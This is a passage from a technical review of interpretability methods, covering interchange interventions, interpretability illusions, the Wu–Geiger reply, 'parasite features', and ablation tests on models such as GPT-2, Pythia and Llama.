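For Geiger and colleagues, any translation that gives control over a network is enough to say that the network implements an algorithm. Many people would also require the alignment to hold on new cases, but Geiger and colleagues use generalisation to judge how much the claim explains. A claim can therefore be true of a narrow set of inputs and still be of little use for predicting what the network will do next.

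Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the algorithm with both equalities, we should expect them to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because they only have to recognise "up" and "down" as different and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the child fails, the variable we interpreted as "same" meant at most "same expression on two faces".

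Likewise, when a network meets a new kind of object, its own processing has to put the right value into the coordinates that the researcher identified. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps help to predict how a model will behave on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. Such variables are justified by their ability to predict behaviour that was not used to find them. Geiger and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, held by the philosopher Nicholas Shea among others, that something counts as a representation only if it plays a central role in how the system generalises. They find this view sensible when the aim is to predict unseen cases.

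A map that has learned the rule itself will also generalise, as the RevNets on the untrained equality network seem to have done, so more test data from the same rule can't reveal this problem.

The algorithm and the network give different answers where the network makes mistakes. Suppose an equality network treats two different but very similar objects as a match. If the source contains such a pair, swapping the network's own variable should carry the value "true" into the base, while a map that compares the objects itself will carry "false". The algorithm's label is also "false", which favours the map, so the researcher has to score the swap against the value the network computed for the source.

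Muratore and Mathis have such data from the science questions, where Gemma answered 79.7% of the 2,241 training questions correctly. They fitted one linear swap to the correct answers and another to Gemma's own probabilities for the four options, then tested both on new questions. Among the 111 test pairs where Gemma had answered the source question wrongly, the swap fitted to Gemma's probabilities transferred the wrong choice in 85.9%, and the swap fitted to the correct answers did so in 72.1%.

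Even the second figure is far above the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four options. The swap was trained on correct answers but still mostly carried over the model's errors, which is hard to explain if the map was computing the answers itself. The map was a 16-dimensional subspace, which no one would expect to contain knowledge of school science. The same test on a RevNet would be more revealing. MIB can't provide it because it removes every example where the model answers the base or the source incorrectly. This filter makes the labels cleaner but discards the examples that best distinguish a map from the network.

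A failure to generalise is also ambiguous, because the map may have had too little training data even if the variable is real. Muratore and Mathis varied the training data for the position swap on the colour questions and kept everything else fixed, including the model. Shuffling which source went with which base barely changed IIA, which went from 89.94% to 89.87%. Drawing the sources from a smaller set of questions reduced it to 84.24%, while using all 383 eligible questions gave 90.84%. Since the model was the same throughout, the loss of more than five points reflects the variety of the sources, not the absence of a variable.

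Optimisation can also fail. Sutter and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, with shared names, on five more versions of the 410M Pythia model that differed only in their random seeds. One version learned the task, but no map scored well on that version. They suspect the map's training was at fault, because they lacked the computing budget to tune it.

Two checks can narrow down the cause of a failed transfer. The first is to train the map on 50, 100 and 200 names. If the score on unseen names rises steadily, lack of data is a good explanation. If it stays flat while the training score is high, the map has probably learned something specific to the training names. The second check is to confirm that the network can do the task on the new inputs, since a variable can't be expected to work where the network fails.

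This last check is not enough, because the model answered the questions with digit labels well and the swap still failed half the time. When this happens, the researcher can fit a second map on the new inputs alone and compare it with the first. If both select nearly the same coordinates, the first map was imprecise and more data should fix it. If the second map works but uses different coordinates, the network may have a separate way of handling the new inputs, and the original claim holds only for the format the researcher tested.

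## Tests of geometry and use

In most of the controls so far, researchers judge a swap by the network's output. They can also examine where the network's hidden states normally lie and test whether it still works without the swapped coordinates. These checks matter because even a very simple map can produce the right outputs by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output.

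### How one swap joins two directions

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues consider sentences that begin "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Both should continue with "is" because their subjects are singular. Suppose a researcher tests a nonsensical algorithm that stores the subject's gender and outputs "is" for a man and "are" for a woman. No competent model of English works this way, so a sound method should fail to find the algorithm's variable.

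Suppose that two coordinates of the hidden state matter here, gender and number. The gender coordinate is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The number coordinate is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The man's sentence is at (gender, number) = (−1, −1), and the woman's is at (1, −1). The model uses only the number coordinate to choose the verb, and continues with "are" whenever that coordinate is above zero.

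The researcher's map re-expresses each state as

z₁ = gender

z₂ = number − gender

The map is linear and invertible, since number equals z₁ + z₂. The man's sentence becomes (−1, 0) and the woman's becomes (1, −2). Swapping z₁ from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), so number is now 1 + 0 = 1 and the model writes "are". The swap raises number along with gender because it holds z₂, which is number minus gender, fixed.

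| Base | Source | (Gender, number) after the swap | Output | Algorithm's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 1) | are | are |
| woman | man | (−1, −3) | is | is |
| man | man | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (1, −1) | is | are |

The last swap does not produce the output its label specifies, because the swap changes nothing and the model normally writes "is" after "woman". In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues set "no change" as the target when both subjects have the same gender.

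This swap measures the difference between source and base along (1, 0) but pushes the state along (1, 1). A rotation has to measure and push along the same direction, which makes the same effect harder to produce but not impossible. A swap along the direction halfway between the two axes moves the man's sentence to (0, 0), exactly on the boundary. If the gender coordinate were −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, the same swap would move the sentence to (0, 2), and the model would write "are".

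### Disconnected and dormant directions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an earlier version of the problem, which they call an interpretability illusion. The illusion combines two directions. Activations along the first, the disconnected direction, differ between inputs but don't affect any later computation. Activations along the second, the dormant direction, are the same for all inputs but would change the output if they were altered.

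The smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Neuron h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing the base's component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the source's changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though h₃ still holds the base's value.

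Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer contains an MLP, a small network that expands the hidden state into a longer list of activations and then compresses it. In GPT-2 Small, the compression reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the longer list have no effect on later computation. These directions span the null space of the compressing matrix.

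Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for directions that encode the order of the names in the IOI task. They found one in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds its result. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to the task. They then removed each direction's null-space part and swapped along the visible part alone. They reasoned that a genuine direction should keep most of its effect.

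The table shows the percentage of the correct name's log-odds advantage over the other name that each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the log odds favor the other name on average.

| Swap | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its visible part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
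| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its visible part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its own. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual-stream direction was genuine. To support the second conclusion, they tested another direction that they did not fit to the model's output. This direction was the change to the residual stream that they calculated would most shift the attention of the later components that copy a name. Swapping along it removed 111.5% of the preference, and swapping along only its visible part removed 106.5%.

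The whole-state swap that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend supports the same warning about the MLP. Replacing all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the network itself does not use the MLP to pass on the order of the names.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information, and that the null-space check can rule out a direction that everyone accepts as genuine.

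Their example is h₃ in the copying network. Its visible part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. They calculate that, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the visible part gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so h₃ would count as an illusion under the check.

This figure depends on the length of the vector. The formula for a swap along one direction assumes a length of one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and the effect shrinks with the square of the length. Rescaling the visible part to length one, as the original code does, restores the whole effect. The altered state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues note this rescaling but expect it to make the loss larger.

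The illusory direction also passes the rescaled check and produces exactly the same state. The copying network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so every direction that affects the output has the same visible part, and the check cannot separate genuine directions from illusory ones. The check is better able to separate them in GPT-2, where up to 768 dimensions of the MLP's activations are visible.

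Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on this calculation. Inputs make the hidden state vary along certain directions, and nothing requires those directions to avoid the null space of the next matrix, so a genuine representation will usually lie partly in the null space. This is a good reason not to reject a direction just for overlapping with the null space, but it doesn't explain why the MLP direction in GPT-2 lost most of its effect while the residual-stream direction did not.

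Wu and colleagues answer that they regard the MLP direction as a failed search rather than a finding, because it changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task about 92% of the time. They also object to the measure of preference, because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing any answer.

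GPT-2's preference for the correct name is much stronger than in that example, with average odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the log odds would leave about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the answer usually stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and three contributions of this size would reverse the answer.

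The objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also looked for illusions in how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction may only implement "return the source's answer", and nothing shows that it would work for any other fact.

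The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what a successful swap means. Whether part of the direction is normally dormant is irrelevant to the claim that the direction can control the output, but it matters to the claim that the network uses the direction to pass on a variable, because a dormant direction passes on nothing in an ordinary run.

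Even this distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the copying network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction carry the signal and leaves one of the other two disconnected and the other dormant. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

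### Harmless and harmful departures

A dormant direction is one example of the wider problem that a swap can put the network into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a state r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

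In the paper's measurements, sparse autoencoders, swaps along a difference of means, and Boundless DAS all produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other.

A departure can be harmless. Write f for the rest of the network's computation and v for the departure. If

f(h + v) = f(h)

for every relevant state h, then v makes no difference to the output. The paper calls the set of such departures the behavioural null space. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. If v lies in the null space of a weight matrix, it does not affect the matrix's output, but it can change the contributions of individual weights, which then cancel. A claim about the whole layer is safe, whereas a claim about one of those weights may be wrong.

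A harmful departure, which the paper calls "pernicious", can take two forms. The altered state may activate a pathway that the network does not normally use for these inputs, and that pathway may produce the output the hypothesis predicts. Alternatively, the altered state may change behaviour in a way the experiment does not measure, so the problem appears only in another context.

One remedy is to train the map with a penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. But it would not reliably prevent the gender swap, because in the worked example the swap moves the man's sentence to (1, 1), where a sentence about "the women" would naturally lie. The model would never reach that state from a sentence about one woman.

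### When a linear map can build a parasite feature

Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for an apparent variable that a map creates by joining two directions the network uses independently. One, the discriminating direction, separates the inputs into two classes, and the other, the steering direction, controls the output. Unlike a disconnected direction, the discriminating direction may affect computation elsewhere in the network. The steering direction need not be dormant, because it may vary naturally. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features.

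They prove that an invertible linear map can always build a parasite feature under three conditions. A discriminating direction must exist, a steering direction must exist, and the classes must be far enough apart. The last condition uses five quantities:

- c: each class lies more than this far from the midpoint along the discriminating direction, on its own side.
- q: the largest difference along that direction between two inputs of the same class.
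- t: the distance from the midpoint along the steering direction beyond which the output is certain.
- m: the farthest that any natural state lies from that midpoint.
- g: the smallest distance between a natural state and the threshold t.

The condition is then

g/q > (m + t)/(2c)

and the two directions must not be parallel. To see where this comes from, suppose they are at right angles and the map pushes λ units along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminating one. A swap between classes moves the state by more than 2cλ. If 2cλ is at least m + t, this carries even the most distant state past the threshold. A swap within a class moves the state by at most qλ, which must be less than g to leave the output alone. A suitable λ exists whenever the inequality holds.

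In the gender example, suppose individual sentences vary slightly, with c = 0.9, q = 0.1, t = 0.5, m = 1 and g = 0.5. The left side of the inequality is 5 and the right side is 0.83, so any λ between those values works, including the λ = 1 used in the worked example. The condition can hold even if the network does not connect gender with verbs.

However, the definition of a steering direction requires the output to be the desired one whenever a state passes the threshold, regardless of all the other coordinates. Real networks will meet this requirement only approximately. The proof also shows only that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged. The unchanged output agrees with the algorithm if the network already gives the algorithm's answer in ordinary runs, as it does for addition but not for the gender rule.

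For rotations, Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem with stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between the classes, so c must exceed m + t. The variation within each class, added up over both directions, must also be less than 2g. The original example fails the first of these requirements, because 0.9 is less than 1.5, but the version with genders at −3 and 3 meets it. (The published proof swaps along the difference of the two directions, which moves the output the wrong way. Their sum works under the same conditions.)

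### Gender, carries and sentiment

The experiments use a map that Sutter and colleagues call rotation+linear. It rotates the whole hidden state, applies an invertible linear step to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of those two. A one-coordinate swap involves only two directions, which always lie in a common plane. For this kind of swap, the map can therefore do everything that an unrestricted invertible linear map can and has twice as many free parameters as a rotation, although Sutter and colleagues describe it as only marginally more expressive than a rotation.

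The gender task used 400 pairs of sentences to train the map and 50 new ones to test it, with interventions at the last token of the subject. The rotation+linear map made gender control the verb in Pythia-1B, with strong effects across layers. Plain rotations had some effect but were less consistent.

Results in two other models show that the extra linear step is not always necessary. Scores are log odds ratios, as in CausalGym. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with rotation+linear and 2.03 with a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53. The rotation in GPT-2 Medium therefore multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 12.5, even though the rule was arbitrary. Sutter and colleagues do not explain why the two maps did about equally well there.

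A nonsensical rule does little harm, because no researcher would propose it. The second task is more worrying because its variable, the carry in two-digit addition, belongs to an algorithm that MIB treats as plausible. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has none. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer to 81.

Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of such problems correctly, but rotations failed to isolate the carry variable. Sutter and colleagues intervened at the last token with the rotation+linear map, which they trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000. This time the swap worked well, best in layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model stores the carry and that the rotations were too rigid to isolate it.

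Sutter and colleagues then kept the carry as the input side of the variable but trained the map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The swap succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases for every number. A carry wouldn't make the model add 3, for example, so the map must be connecting information about the carry to a general ability to raise or lower the answer. This makes the result for 10 much weaker evidence of a carry variable, although it doesn't rule out a real one elsewhere in the model.

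The researchers found a similar effect for sentiment. Given "The concert was impressive and rewarding", Llama should classify the sentiment from the adjectives, but they trained the map to make entertainment words produce "positive" and food words produce "negative". On new nouns and adjectives, swaps between the two topics multiplied the target label's probability relative to the other label by about 37.

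### The landscape test

To see how these swaps work, Sutter and colleagues examined the plane formed by the two coordinates that the linear step mixes. For each point in the plane, they took a random test prompt, moved its hidden state to that point, and recorded how the output changed. They then marked where the prompts' hidden states naturally lie.

If the network uses the variable, each input should already lie in the region that produces the output attributed to it. The researchers confirmed this in a genuine case, subject-verb number agreement. Singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separated the inputs could also be used to steer the output.

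In the gender and carry maps, by contrast, the two classes of input lay apart along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other. Both classes lay in a zone where the output stayed the same, so moving a state from one class's region to the other's does not change the output. The swap works only because it moves the state to a third region.

The same idea suggests a simpler test, swapping both coordinates of the plane at once, which needs no picture. In the worked example, this moves the man's sentence to (1, −1), the woman's natural position, and the model still writes "is". A swap of a genuine number variable would keep its effect, because the plural sentence's natural position already produces "are". If the effect disappears, the single-coordinate swap probably depended on separating two coordinates that normally change together, though the plane could instead contain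 two real effects that cancel each other.

The landscape test shows how a particular swap works, but it can't show that the network lacks the variable. Llama might store the carry in a non-linear form, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, or in another plane. The test also requires a swap with only two coordinates to inspect, so it doesn't work for an eight-layer RevNet that swaps half of the hidden state.

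### The ablation test and its critics

The landscape test concerns geometry, while an ablation test checks whether the network needs the coordinates. Sutter and colleagues deleted the learned plane from Llama's hidden state at layer 20 and let the model finish each addition problem.

| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 99.1% |
| Learned plane deleted | 98.8% |
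| Random plane deleted (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

When both ones digits are random, 45% of problems involve a carry. If Llama obtained the carry only from this plane, deleting the plane should have caused errors on a large share of the problems. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so the plane is clearly not the model's only source for the carry. The plane may still matter somewhat, because the drop is slightly larger than for random planes, by about two and a half standard deviations if the ±0.13 is one standard deviation. The gender task can't be tested this way, because the model never follows the gender rule to begin with.

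Sutter and colleagues treat the small drop as strong evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't use the plane. They note that other researchers have found that later parts of a language model can compensate when someone removes a component, so a network might use the plane in ordinary runs and rely on a backup only when the plane is missing.

Jiang's more basic objection, in *Refit the Probe* (2026), is that deleting the direction a probe uses does not remove the variable. Researchers often take a small drop in accuracy after this deletion as evidence that the network does not need the variable. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network fails if later layers read the first copy and works as before if they read the second, but neither result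 shows what would happen without y.

Jiang tested this in small networks of five architectures on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, composing permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Each combination of architecture and task had four trained networks. After one direction was deleted, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

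A stricter method deletes one probe direction, fits a new probe, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or a fixed limit is reached. On the bit and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole set of directions removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The networks therefore did depend on the information the probes decoded, although the one-direction test had suggested otherwise.

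On the bracket task, this method reached its limit of 100 deleted directions in a 128-dimensional hidden state, where even deleting 100 random directions removed between 31% and 64% of the accuracy above chance. The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect. In one network trained on the bit task, no probe could do much better than chance after 23 deletions, yet the network still solved the task.

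Given Jiang's argument, deleting two dimensions almost certainly leaves the carry readable elsewhere in Llama, so the ablation doesn't show that the model can add without a carry variable. The objection is less damaging to the narrower claim about the learned plane. If the network added two equal copies of the carry, it would survive the loss of one, but swapping one would make the two conflict instead of reversing the answer. Ordinary redundancy therefore doesn't explain how the plane can control the answer when the network works almost as well without it. Either the swap affects the answer more strongly than the network's own signal does, as can happen with a parasite feature, or the network has a backup that takes over only when the plane is missing.

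One useful further experiment would be to delete the plane found for genuine number agreement. If the model still chose the right verbs, the ablation test would have little power to detect use. Another would be to apply Jiang's repeated deletion to the carry in Llama, with random deletions of the same size for comparison. This would show whether addition depends on linearly readable information about the carry, but not whether the model reads that information from the plane the map found.

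### Which earlier controls a parasite feature passes

A parasite feature can pass many of the earlier controls because both of its directions are real and the map only has to connect them.

| Control | Likely result for a parasite feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs and new words | Passes | The two directions also work for inputs outside the training set |
| Limit on the map's complexity | Passes | A single linear swap is enough |
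| Random directions | Passes | Very few directions both separate the inputs and steer the output |
| Untrained network | Probably passes | Training creates useful steering directions, so the trained network should score higher |
| Arbitrary outputs | Fails in the carry task | The map can change the answer by 3 as easily as by 10 |
| Whole-state swap | Depends on the task | The source's own answer must match the counterfactual label |

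The control with arbitrary outputs has the same weakness as the "dog" and "give" test. A map can redirect a genuine variable too, so the carry map's failure is a reason for further tests but doesn't show that its variable isn't genuine.

The whole-state swap easily reveals the problem with the gender map. Replacing the entire state at "man" with the state from "woman" should still give "is", so the network has no effect for the fitted swap to isolate. In the carry task, a whole-state swap near the end of the model would tend to bring in the source's entire answer, 29, when the label is 81. This swap fails whether or not the model has a carry variable, so it can't distinguish a parasite feature from a genuine one.
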